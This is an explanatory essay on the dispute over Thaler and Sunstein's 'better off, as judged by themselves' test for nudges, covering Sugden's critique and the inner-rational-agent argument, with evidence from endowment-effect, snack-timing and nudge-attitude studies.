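# The "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges and Sugden's opportunity-based alternative

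## Why is it hard to read a person's welfare from their choices?

A nudge is a change in how options are presented, meant to steer a person's choice without removing any option or much altering its cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, say in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden replies that this test requires each person to have a consistent reasoner inside them, and proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead. The dispute stems from the older problem of inferring people's welfare from their choices. This problem belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies whether a policy or a market leaves people better or worse off.

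### From choice to welfare

Economists can observe what a person buys but not how well that person's life is going. To infer welfare from purchases, they usually rely on two assumptions, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) set out at the start of their critique, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The first is that people have stable preferences over everything economically relevant, and that these do not vary with context. The second is that people are better off the more fully they satisfy those preferences.

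Suppose a worker chooses an apple over a Mars bar. If the worker has a fixed ranking of snacks, the choice shows that the apple ranks higher. If welfare means getting what one ranks higher, the worker is also better off with the apple. The economist doesn't have to judge which snack is better, which is much of the method's appeal. The method also gives values in money, since the most someone would pay for a thing measures how much they want it.

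Economists knew that people sometimes make mistaken choices. As the philosopher Hausman (2022) recalls in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, they took these mistakes to be unsystematic and treated them as noise. Random errors average out over enough shoppers, but anyone can push choices in one direction by rewording the question, and that bias remains however many shoppers there are.

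Economists who infer a person's preferences from their choices assume that the person has a fixed ranking of the options. Let *c*(*S*, *f*) be what a person picks from a set of options *S* under a presentation *f*. A fixed ranking requires that *c*(*S*, *f*) = *c*(*S*, *g*) for any two presentations *f* and *g*. If the person picks *x* over *y* under *f*, but *y* over *x* under *g*, the economist would have to rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *x*, which is impossible in a single ranking. A preference between the same two options that changes with how or when someone presents them is called context-dependent.

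### A mug and a snack

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and marked, for each of the same amounts, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Buyers marked whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

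Sellers and choosers would both leave with either a mug or a sum of money, and neither group had to pay for anything, so the researchers called their positions "strictly identical". Yet at a price of $5, at least half the sellers would keep the mug, while at least half the choosers would take the cash. The researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia and left the price tags on the mugs. This time the median seller wanted $7.00 for a mug, twice the $3.50 at which the median chooser valued one, and the median buyer would pay only $2.00.

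Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had checked whether the students misunderstood the task or haggled out of habit. In earlier rounds, they ran markets under the same rules for tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum. Trade in tokens reached 91 percent of the volume that standard theory predicts, compared with 31 percent for mugs, pens and folding binoculars. Four or five rounds of practice did not close the gap. In a separate experiment without money, Knetsch gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for Swiss chocolate; 89 percent kept the mug. In a class that started with the chocolate, 10 percent ended up with a mug. In a class that chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug.

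The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Only an owner sees parting with the mug as a loss. Psychologists have proposed rival explanations, including inertia. Whatever the cause, it is hard to use these figures to measure welfare. Suppose a university can buy mugs at $5 each and wants to know whether its students would be better off with a mug or with $5. Judging by the choosers' figures, the typical student would be better off with the cash. But if the university hands out the mugs and then offers to buy them back at $5, the sellers' figures imply that the typical student would be worse off accepting.

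Owning a mug changes the chooser's situation, if only slightly. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) changed only the time of day at which they asked people to choose. They offered free snacks to 200 employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Everyone picked a snack to be delivered a week later. Half the workers picked just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Within each half, half expected the snack after lunch and half in the late afternoon, making four groups of 50. The share of each group that picked an unhealthy snack was as follows.

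| | Delivery after lunch | Delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Picked after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Picked in the late afternoon | 44% | 78% |

(Two of the four figures, the 44 and the 56, come out two points lower elsewhere in the paper.)

The difference between the columns makes sense, since someone who expects to be hungry at five o'clock next week has a reason to order something filling. The difference between the rows is harder to justify, because the snacks and the hour of eating them stay the same. Workers who chose while hungry were about 20 percentage points more likely to order junk food for the following week. Infante and his co-authors point out that these workers knew the snacks and knew how their appetite changes over a day, so it is hard to see today's hunger as a good reason for next week's order.

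The researchers then came back with the snacks and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the earlier order. Roughly seven in ten of those who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy, while no more than 8 percent of those who had ordered junk food in any group switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute this later switch to the extra weight people give to the present, and illustrate it with a numerical example. Suppose a person counts everything after the present period at half its value. Fruit brings 25 units of satisfaction when eaten and 200 in the next period, while chocolate brings 100 in each. If the person chooses when it is time to eat, fruit scores 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and chocolate scores 100 + ½ × 100 = 150. One period earlier, all the satisfaction is still in the future, so fruit scores ½ × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate scores ½ × 200 = 100. The person plans to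 eat fruit and then eats chocolate, although the satisfaction from each has not changed.

The choices alone don't show whether the plan or the later choice reflects what the worker really likes. An observer can favor the plan because it gives every future period the same weight and because fruit is healthier, but those reasons don't come from the choices. The same choices are consistent with the worker realizing, with the Mars bar in hand, that they prefer it, and with last week's order for an apple not reflecting their real taste. The mug valuations raise the same problem. Infante and colleagues stress that a twofold difference in valuation may well be irrational, but that this does not settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler called loss aversion a fundamental characteristic of preferences, and did not regard the gap as a mistake that experience would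 remove.

Some choices are easier to call mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy markets in which rival firms sell the same product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It seems safe to call this a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same electricity, and anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking the customer. There is no similar ranking for choices between having a mug and not having one, or between an apple and a Mars bar.

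Asking people how happy they are, instead of studying their choices, does not help much either. Their answers also shift with context, because the weight they give to each part of their lives depends on what they happen to be thinking about when asked.

### The cafeteria director's problem

If presentation can affect choices this much, whoever controls it has some power over other people. Thaler and Sunstein call this person a choice architect. Examples include the designer of a ballot paper, a doctor who describes the available treatments to a patient, and an employer who draws up the enrolment form for a health plan. Most choice architects don't know that they are one. A choice architect nudges people by using this power to steer them while keeping every option available at about the same price. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not.

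Libertarian paternalism is Thaler and Sunstein's programme for using that power well. It is paternalist because the choice architect deliberately steers people towards their own good, and libertarian because they remain free to choose otherwise. Its best evidence comes from pensions, including Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's study of a savings plan, which Sunstein and Thaler cite in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). Workers at first had to sign up for the plan. When enrolment became automatic, with a right to opt out, initial participation rose from 49 to 86 percent.

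Nudges of this sort affect people's choices only when those choices depend on context. A worker with a settled view about retirement saving will sign up or opt out whatever the form's default is. So the people a choice architect can influence are those whose choices are a poor guide to what they prefer.

Sunstein and Thaler face this directly, with an example that has followed the subject ever since. The director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever stands early in the line. (The cafeteria is imaginary. In the 2008 version, rearranging the food changes the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent, and that number is part of the story, not a measurement.) How should the director order the food? Sunstein and Thaler consider four policies:

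1. Choose the order that would make the customers best off, all things considered.
2. Choose the order at random.
3. Choose the order that would make the customers as obese as possible.
4. Give the customers what they would choose on their own.

Someone who dislikes paternalism will want a cafeteria director to give customers what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler answer that, within a certain range, the director can't do this. The food has to be in some order, and every order influences what some customers take. The director would need to know what customers wanted before the food was arranged, but if the order has a significant effect on what they take, Sunstein and Thaler conclude, "their true 'preferences' do not formally exist". The director can then only arrange the food at random, to harm the customers, or to benefit them, and Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone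 would defend either of the first two. They call the anti-paternalist position "incoherent" because nobody in the director's place can avoid affecting what people choose.

The cafeteria example shows that somebody must arrange the display and that the arrangement will have effects, but it doesn't follow that the director must aim at the customers' welfare. A director could aim at profit, as many do, and Sunstein and Thaler allow that a cafeteria whose food is healthy but tastes terrible will lose business to competitors. A director could also arrange the food at random. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein grant that a random order is "in one sense neutral", but object that across a school district it would leave the children at some schools with worse diets than those at others. This objection is fair, but it assumes that someone can tell a better diet from a worse one without consulting the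 children's choices.

The argument also applies to fewer choices than the cafeteria example suggests, because people already have some settled preferences. Hausman imagines a long-standing vegetarian who would not order a steak however the menu was printed. But when choosing among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes, she may make up a ranking on the spot, and a different typeface might have led her to a different one. Many preferences are probably settled in some respects and unsettled in others, and the director's difficulty arises only where they are unsettled.

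Inferring welfare from choices is seriously difficult when people's preferences are soft. The cafeteria director's job is to make the customers "best off", and economists usually judged what was best for people by looking at what they chose. But here the customers' choices depend on how the director arranges the food. If fruit comes first and they take fruit, the standard method counts fruit as best for them. If cake had come first and they had taken cake, the same method would have counted cake as best.

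One answer is to correct the preferences that choices reveal. On this view, people's choices reflect what they really want but also inattention, temptation and the way options are displayed, so economists should remove those effects to reconstruct the latent preference that error-free choices would reveal. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman, and find it in the work of Thaler and Sunstein and in much of behavioural welfare economics, which measures welfare by preferences corrected for behavioural errors. Sugden's answer is to stop using preferences as the measure and ask how wide a range of things people could obtain if they chose to, whatever they actually choose.

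## What does "better off, as judged by themselves" mean?

In the opening chapter of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein write that their recommendations should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". A few pages later they add that people's lives could go better "as judged by their own preferences, not those of some bureaucrat". In *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler complained that critics kept missing the point and wondered whether the italicized phrase should also have been in bold and a large font. He wrote, "We just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors." In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden collected these passages and argued that the phrase has two meanings, and that Thaler and Sunstein switch between them without saying so.

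Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, defends the standard on two grounds. First, people who believe that a policy has made them worse off are very probably right, so an official who cares about their welfare should listen to them. Second, an official who makes people worse off, judged by their own tastes and values, fails to respect their autonomy and dignity. Sunstein thinks the standard is "fairly straightforward to apply" in most real cases.

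Sugden finds the standard much harder to apply. He agrees with Sunstein that it allows two people in similar circumstances to disagree about what is good for them without either being wrong, and that the choice architect should go by their judgements even if experts disagree. But one person can make conflicting judgements about the same choice. A customer may favor fruit when planning the day, cake when standing in front of it, and fruit again later that afternoon. The choice architect has to know which of these judgements counts, or whether the one that counts is a judgement the customer never actually made.

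### An error-free choice and a broken resolution

Thaler and Sunstein suggest an answer immediately after stating the standard. They promise to show that people often make "pretty bad decisions", which they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this error-free reading, people are judged by their latent preferences, meaning the ones they would have under those four conditions. Nobody has ever met all four, so the choice architect can't discover a person's latent preferences by asking them or watching what they do.

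The error-free reading applies very widely, because almost any regrettable choice involves some gap in attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower. Sugden objects that a choice architect can simply assume the gap exists. Thaler and Sunstein observe that more than 60 percent of Americans are overweight or obese, cite the evidence that obesity raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes, and conclude that people can't all be choosing the best diet for themselves. They infer from people's weight that someone's reasoning must have gone wrong, without identifying the mistake. The inference depends on Thaler and Sunstein's judgment, rather than the eaters' own, that health matters more than the pleasure of eating.

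Sugden says that this argument is ordinary paternalism, and that adding "as judged by themselves" makes no difference to it. He doesn't say that governments should leave people's diets alone.

Thaler and Sunstein do offer one piece of evidence about the eaters' own views, which is that many smokers, drinkers and overeaters pay other people to help them make better decisions. This fits a narrower, self-control reading of the standard. The judgement that counts is then one that the person really holds, and still holds while acting against it. (Philosophers call such lapses akrasia.)

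The best example is a dinner party described in *Nudge*. Thaler put out a large bowl of cashew nuts, saw his guests eating them so fast that they would have little appetite for dinner, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him. If they were free to follow the nuts into the kitchen, Thaler had nudged them, much as a cafeteria director does by moving the cake to the back of the counter. Their thanks are good evidence that they had wanted to stop even as they reached for more, and Sugden accepts that Thaler gave them what they wanted.

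Sugden is also willing to accept the case of Tom, a dieter in *Nudge* who goes to a business dinner expecting to have one glass of wine and no dessert. The host then orders a second bottle, and the waiter brings over the dessert cart. If Tom admits, while ordering the crème brûlée, that he is acting against his better judgement, he might well have welcomed a nudge. A sincere admission establishes what Tom judges to be good for him, which is all the standard requires. It may not establish what is good for him, since, as Hausman notes, people can be wrong to regard their own choices as mistakes.

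The two readings give different results in one of Thaler and Sunstein's own examples. They argue that nudges are useful where people get little feedback on their choices, and mention someone who eats a high-fat diet for years with no warning signs until the heart attack. Sugden calls this person Bill and imagines that he thinks throughout those years that he is eating sensibly. With complete information Bill would presumably eat less fat, so on the error-free reading a nudge towards salad makes him better off by his own judgement. On the self-control reading it doesn't, because he has made no resolution to eat differently. The same goes for most of the rare, difficult decisions for which Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges, such as choosing a college. A student who uses the best information available, and reasons about it as well as they can, can hardly also think that they are choosing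 against their better judgement.

Thaler could reply that he wrote about what people *would* call errors, and that Bill would call his diet an error if someone explained the risk to him. This seems a fair reply in Bill's case, because he is mistaken about a fact and surely doesn't want a heart attack. Sugden answers that an observer isn't entitled to attribute that judgement to Bill before Bill has made it. But Sugden's argument is stronger when applied to someone who knows the facts and chooses the cake anyway.

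### Eight reasons for choosing cake

Jane is a customer at Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria. She is healthy but seriously overweight, knows what dieticians advise, and usually chooses cream cake over fruit. Sugden imagines a questionnaire that asks people like Jane which of several statements best represents their reasons. He suggests eight statements and matches each with a psychological mechanism that might explain it.

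| Jane's reason for choosing cake | What a psychologist might suspect |
|---|---|
| (a) I always resolve not to have cake, but I can't resist when I see it | Failure of self-control |
| (b) I love rich food, and living to a great age doesn't appeal to me | Difficulty imagining what makes old people happy |
| (c) I'll switch to a healthier diet in a few years | Procrastination |
| (d) Most people I know eat just as badly | Copying others |
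| (e) My grandparents were thin and died fairly young | Trusting family experience over statistics |
| (f) My grandparents were fat and lived to a ripe old age | Trusting family experience over statistics |
| (g) The experts will have changed their minds in a few years | Adjusting beliefs to fit a preference |
| (h) I put on weight whatever I eat | Self-deception about how much she eats |

A choice architect who adopts the error-free reading can treat all eight answers as symptoms of error. But (a) is the only answer in which Jane says that she has failed to do what she meant to do. In the other seven, she thinks she has chosen what is best for her on balance, and that the experts' advice doesn't take account of her circumstances. Sugden guesses that few people would pick (a), because people prefer not to explain their own behaviour as a mistake. He didn't give anyone the questionnaire, and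 relies on social experience and on what psychologists know about procrastination, conformity and self-deception.

He also considers the objection that he has biased the comparison, since (a) is the only statement worded as a confession. He therefore rewrites (a) so that Jane says she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but has it when she is in the mood and doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. If Jane says this calmly, with no cake in sight, it is hard to maintain that eating cake goes against her own judgement, even though an observer may call her statement a rationalization.

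Some of the eight answers are more awkward for Thaler and Sunstein than others. Several rest on claims that someone could check. A food diary would test (h), and (e) and (f) rely on evidence from a few relatives. If Jane changed her mind after seeing better evidence, the new choice would still be hers. Answers (b) and the rewritten (a) are difficult because they express a view about how to live, which more information need not change. If Jane holds such a view, a choice architect who nudges her towards fruit is overruling her, however gently. Sugden would like defenders of such nudges to admit their paternalism and argue for it openly.

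### Paternalism about means

Sunstein (2017) replied in the same journal, the *International Review of Economics*, with *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. He abbreviates "as judged by themselves" to AJBT. Below, "the AJBT standard" means the requirement that a nudge make choosers better off, as judged by themselves.

Sunstein says that Sugden has mistaken the standard's purpose, and that he and Thaler never meant to deny being paternalists. They "embrace" a mild paternalism and use the AJBT standard to "discipline the content of paternalistic interventions", so that a choice architect may steer people only towards their own ends. Sunstein compares a nudge to a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination and the device finds the route, on the assumption that it can do so better than the driver. Sunstein counts this as paternalism about means, since it does not change the driver's ends.

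In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) accepts that Thaler and Sunstein are open about their paternalism, since they put the word in the name of their programme. But he reads the line about "some bureaucrat" as an attempt to head off criticism from people who dislike paternalism. He also argues that if a GPS is paternalistic, then so are a road atlas, a car mechanic, a chef and a gardener, and the word no longer means anything useful. Sugden's argument is the stronger one here, because drivers switch the device on and type in where they want to go, whereas the cafeteria's customers haven't asked the director to guide their choices.

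Still, many nudges resemble a GPS in the way that matters to Sunstein, because the person already has a destination. These are the first of his three categories of nudges. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. When the university starts to enrol staff automatically, with a right to opt out, she stays in. Luke and Edna are both glad of the nudge, and both wanted the result before anyone nudged them, so the choice architect doesn't have to guess at their preferences.

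Sugden doesn't dispute these cases, but he would describe them differently. Sunstein says that Luke and Edna have clear "antecedent" preferences, meaning preferences they held before the nudge. Sugden says that what matters is that their preferences don't depend on context. Luke wants his pills whether or not his phone has just buzzed. Sunstein and Sugden's disagreement about the third category depends on this difference.

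The second category covers self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. When his government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them and quits. Joan, a student, would like to drink less but finds it difficult. She cuts back after her university tells students, accurately, that four in five of them drink no more than twice a month. Ted and Joan welcome the nudge both beforehand and afterwards. Sugden agrees that the AJBT standard has a clear meaning for people like them, and he and Sunstein differ only over how many such people there are.

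### Do people want nudges for themselves?

To find out, Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He first told them that "many people believe" they have a self-control problem, serious or minor, such as eating, smoking or drinking too much or saving too little. He then asked whether they believed they had any such problem. Seventy percent said they did (55 percent agreed "somewhat" and 15 percent "strongly"), 22 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Sunstein called the survey preliminary but took it as evidence against Sugden's guess.

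Sugden objected that the question sets a very low bar, since a single issue in any part of life is enough for a yes. He also pointed out that the words "many people believe" are a nudge, much like the one that gets Joan to drink less. Both objections are sound. In addition, someone who admits to saving too little has not said that they want a choice architect to help them save, let alone that they want a cafeteria to influence what they eat by moving the cake out of sight.

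Sugden proposed looking instead at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. Some gambling sites have a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report from March 2016, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had about 3,000 lockouts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users.

This is evidence of what people do, so it is better than answers to a leading question, but it is hard to interpret. Most of the 2.7 million may have had no problem to control. Those who did may have lacked the resolve to press the button, and shutting oneself out of an account is much more drastic than accepting a nudge. The weekly rate also does not show how many different people use the button in a year. The figure therefore probably understates how many gamblers would admit to a problem, and nobody can say by how much.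 Sugden conceded that he had not explored the data.

Sunstein's other evidence is that large majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia endorse nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden replied that voters may approve of a nudge because they think it good for other people, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. The surveys do include cases of people approving of nudges meant for others. In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) asked 250 American adults about a nudge for children, placing salads first in the line in school cafeterias, and 58 percent were in favor and 25 percent against.

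In a second study, Jung and Mellers tried to separate the two motives. They described ten nudges to 800 Americans. Some respondents read that a policy would help "you", and others that it would help "all members of society". Support hardly differed between the two versions. On a scale from −3 to 3, defaults, such as automatic enrolment in a medical plan, averaged about 0.2 in both versions, and nudges that only gave people information averaged about 1.7. Sunstein cites the study as evidence that people want nudges for themselves. Sugden thinks this overstates the result, because the policy would affect everybody in both versions, and Jung and Mellers changed only the description.

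Sugden also points to a conflicting result. Cornwell and Krantz (2014) found more support for policies when they explained them by their effects on "people" than by their effects on "you". However, most of the policies they described were taxes, fines or subsidies, which are not nudges. Neither experiment is a good test of the AJBT standard, because both measure how much a pronoun affects approval of a public policy. Someone can approve of a policy without thinking that their own choices need correcting.

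Support depends much more on the kind of nudge than on the pronoun. Jung and Mellers found that 88 percent supported giving new employees information about a medical plan, while 57 percent supported making the plan the default. For organ donation, the figures were 82 and 39 percent. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports experiments in three countries in which most participants accepted nudges from the government, but a substantial share opposed them and would have preferred plain information. *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences* (Urban, 2025) summarizes a more recent experiment with 14,000 Americans, which also found strong support for informing people and significant resistance to taking their choice away. Information is the easiest kind of nudge to reconcile with the AJBT standard, since people can decide for themselves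 what to make of it, but its popularity doesn't extend to defaults.

Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Better off, as judged by themselves*. They asked 1,715 people in the United States and Britain how acceptable it would be to use certain nudges to change *their own* behaviour. Each person rated five nudges, one each for exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and personal finance, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people saw nudges whose workings are easy to spot, like traffic-light labels on food, and others saw less obvious ones, like smaller plates. The average ratings were 7.3 for exercise, 7.0 for diet, 6.5 for both smoking and alcohol, and 4.7 for finance. The more obvious nudges scored about a point higher.

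Gold and colleagues also asked respondents how well each nudge would work on them and how much they wanted to change their behaviour in that way. People who expected a nudge to work on them found it more acceptable. The wish to change accounted for all of this link for exercise, and for part of it for diet, alcohol and finance. The researchers conclude that, in a sense, people accept nudges because the nudges will make them better off by their own judgement.

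This is better evidence for Sunstein than his own survey, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers told participants at the start that the methods were designed to help people make the best decisions for their own health and wellbeing, which is the point in dispute. And only about 250 of the 1,715 said they smoked, so the smoking nudge was not aimed at most of the people who rated it. The low score for finance also fits Sugden's view. Gold and colleagues suggest that people largely agree on what a healthy diet is, whereas the best investment depends on a person's attitude to risk. In a separate question, 63 percent said nobody should use psychological methods to influence investment decisions.

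Van den Akker and Sunstein (2025), in *Do people like financial nudges?*, looked more closely at finance and incidentally measured the gap between approving of a nudge and wanting it. They showed each of 1,891 Australians descriptions of eight nudges towards saving more or spending less, and asked how far they agreed with statements about them on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.50 for "I approve of this intervention" and 3.26 for "I would make use of this intervention". The second figure fell to 3.20 if the respondent's own bank were to apply the nudge. Since 3 is neutral, people were only about half as positive about using the nudges as about approving of them. The scenarios were hypothetical, and an Australian bank funded the study and employs van den Akker. Sugden would expect the gap, though some people may not have needed help with their spending. However, average willingness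 to use the nudges was still slightly positive, which is more than he would lead one to expect.

Studies of people who have experienced a nudge are rarer. Gold and colleagues mention a conference that made the vegetarian meal the default, which raised the share of people choosing it from 13 to 89 percent. Of those exposed to the new default, 90 percent approved of the change. Support was lower in an office that set its adjustable desks to standing height by default, where 56.5 percent of employees found it acceptable to influence them unconsciously in this way. Unlike people asked to imagine a nudge, these people knew what it was like. But they judged it after it had influenced them, and they might have been just as content with the opposite default.

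### When the nudge makes the preference

Sunstein's third category covers cases where that is true. Mary's employer enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but has limited coverage and a high deductible (the amount she must pay before the insurance does). She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in Gold, which costs more and covers more, and she prefers Gold. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, emphasising how much he could lose without it, and Thomas decides to have it. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, emphasising how much he could lose by having it, and Thomas decides not to.

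Neither Mary nor Thomas seems to have had a preference before the nudge, so the choice architect has no earlier preference to follow. If the choice architect uses their judgement afterwards instead, nudges in opposite directions both meet the standard, because Mary would judge herself better off with whichever option she ended up with, Bronze or Gold.

Sunstein admits that the AJBT standard doesn't determine which plan Mary's employer should make the default, but he maintains that it still narrows the choice. His example is Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie meals at her employer's cafeteria until the employer moves the salad and fruit to the most visible spot. She now chooses salad and fruit, and likes them a lot. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed. Similarly, if Mary would be content with Bronze or Gold but would resent a third plan, her employer may not choose the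 third.

Sunstein says "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis" when choosing among those that remain. The employer would have to find out how well Mary would fare under each plan, or see which plan well-informed people pick when there is no default. Sunstein is not entirely comfortable with this category, because a choice architect who can change what people want can also win their approval. He recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

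Sugden objects that the standard may not even narrow the choice. Sunstein assumes that a nudge changes Thomas's preference and that the new preference lasts. But Thomas was open to influence because his preference depends on how someone presents the options, and the doctor has not changed that. If, shortly before the operation, he looks at a medical website that dwells on the risks, he may wish that he had refused, because his approval depended on how the doctor presented the decision. So when an official asks whether Thomas judges himself better off, the answer will depend on when and how they ask, which is the difficulty that the standard was supposed to resolve.

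How often this happens is an empirical question, and Sugden says only that Thomas *may* change his mind. Some judgements probably settle. Gretchen has eaten the salad and knows whether she likes it, and Mary might be content with Bronze for years. But Thomas can never compare having the operation with not having it, and Mary may feel differently about Bronze after a large hospital bill. Sunstein would need evidence that people's judgements after a nudge are stable, and he doesn't give any.

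Appealing directly to welfare reopens the question of whose judgement counts. Sunstein writes that people's own judgements are the "lodestar", and then, "to be a bit more specific", that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good way to test for it. Sugden points out that these are different claims. If welfare is the goal and the chooser is only usually the best judge of it, a well-advised choice architect might sometimes judge better and could overrule the chooser. Thaler insists that he and Sunstein don't want this. Sugden suggests making respect for the chooser's judgement the rule that choice architects must follow, and treating the point about welfare as the reason for the rule. This works for Luke and Edna, but in Thomas's case the rule requires the doctor to follow a judgement that changes with what the doctor says.

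Later in 2017, in a handbook chapter also called *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, Sunstein kept the same three categories and the same proposal to inquire directly into welfare in the hard cases. In his reply to Sugden he also defended the error-free reading, writing that it is often "psychologically fine" to think that people have preferences that bias or missing information prevents them from satisfying. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein need that assumption. To constrain anybody, the AJBT standard has to favor one of Thomas's two judgements over the other. It can do so only if Thomas has a latent preference about the operation that doesn't depend on how the doctor describes it, and Sugden doubts that he does.

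## Does the standard assume a hidden rational agent?

Sugden's doubt about Thomas comes from the paper on preference purification that he wrote with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. Thaler and Sunstein like to contrast "Humans", the fallible people they write about, with "Econs", the flawless choosers of economics textbooks. Infante and colleagues argue that Thaler and Sunstein have not got rid of the Econ, but have moved it inside the Human. The argument concerns the error-free reading of the AJBT standard, and it has four steps:

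1. A choice architect who follows the standard must go by the chooser's own judgements, not by an outsider's view of what is good for people.
2. The judgements that people express in their choices change with context, so the choice architect needs latent preferences that don't.
3. Those preferences are supposed to come from error-free reasoning, so such reasoning must be able to rank the options, and to rank them the same way in every context.
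4. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives any reason to expect that it can.

The complaint that latent preferences are hard to measure was already familiar. Infante and his co-authors go further and conclude that there is no general reason to think people have such preferences at all. Their critics reject different steps of the argument.

### What purification needs

Suppose Joe, a customer at the cafeteria, takes either cake or fruit, whichever is in front, and would even pay a little extra for it. An economist who wants to purify Joe's preferences asks what Joe would choose if he made no errors. The director then arranges the food to match that choice.

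This only works if Joe's latent preference stays the same however the director arranges the food. If he latently preferred cake when cake was in front and fruit when fruit was in front, either order would suit him once the director had adopted it. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume, without ever defending it, that latent preferences are independent of context.

The ranking must also be Joe's own. A dietician can produce a stable ranking of cake and fruit by their effect on his arteries, but if the director wanted to use that ranking, she would have no reason to reconstruct his preferences. She reconstructs them to respect his view of how much health matters compared with pleasure, and she can't count on an outside measure to make that view consistent.

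Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences sometimes vary with context, but doesn't think economists should therefore stop using them to judge welfare. He argues that economists should find the "source" of each context-dependent choice in the person's decision-making, which determines whether they may correct it. If a customer took cake because a pillar hid the fruit, an economist could presumably correct for the pillar. This seems sensible, and it defends purification when something has plainly gone wrong. But it doesn't help the director with a customer who sees everything on the counter and wants the cake more when it is in front. That customer has two true preferences, and the director still has to decide which to satisfy.

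Infante and colleagues use the term "inner rational agent" for the source of the supposed stable ranking, and picture it as a reasoner inside a shell of ordinary human psychology. When attention lapses, the reasoner lacks information. When cognitive ability runs out, its calculations go wrong, and when self-control fails, its decisions are not carried out. No behavioural economist believes that people are really built like this, and Infante and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They mean only an assumed capacity to form context-independent judgements about one's own good by reasoning without error. They object that behavioural economists assume this capacity without evidence, while criticizing other economists for assuming that people are rational.

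### SuperReasoner goes to the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein remark that the people they know don't have Einstein's intellect, a computer's memory or Gandhi's willpower. This is uncontroversial, but it encourages readers to infer that people's choices depend on context because they lack these things. Infante and colleagues test that inference by imagining SuperReasoner, who has all three and knows everything in every publication and database. In all other respects he is Joe, with Joe's tastes and feelings. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect what he takes.

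SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he can resist it if he decides to. He still has to decide how to weigh enjoyment against health. If some formula gave the answer, he could compute it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose, then, that his reasoning doesn't let him conclude that the cake is better all things considered, that the fruit is, or that they are exactly equal.

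Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is in front. He breaks no rule of reasoning if he acts on that feeling, because he doesn't believe that moving a cake forward makes it more valuable. He has run out of reasons and still has to eat something. His choices depend on the display although he has made no mistake, so an economist can't infer that Joe has made one just because Joe's choices depend on it too.

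The thought experiment doesn't prove that people's reasoning leaves cake and fruit unranked, but Infante and colleagues don't need it to, because anyone who purifies Joe's preferences has to assume that his reasoning would rank them. Thoma (2026) gives some support for doubting this assumption in *The precision fallacy*, arguing that economists model people's attitudes as precise when those attitudes are often fuzzy.

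A defender of purification could insist that a rational person has a complete ranking, one that covers every pair of options. In a 2012 book, Hausman wrote that preferences must be complete if they are to settle every choice, but he did not claim that sound reasoning always makes them complete. Infante and colleagues reply that, even if rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could comply only by making up the missing preferences, arbitrarily if necessary. The director could not know which preferences SuperReasoner would make up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had those preferences all along.

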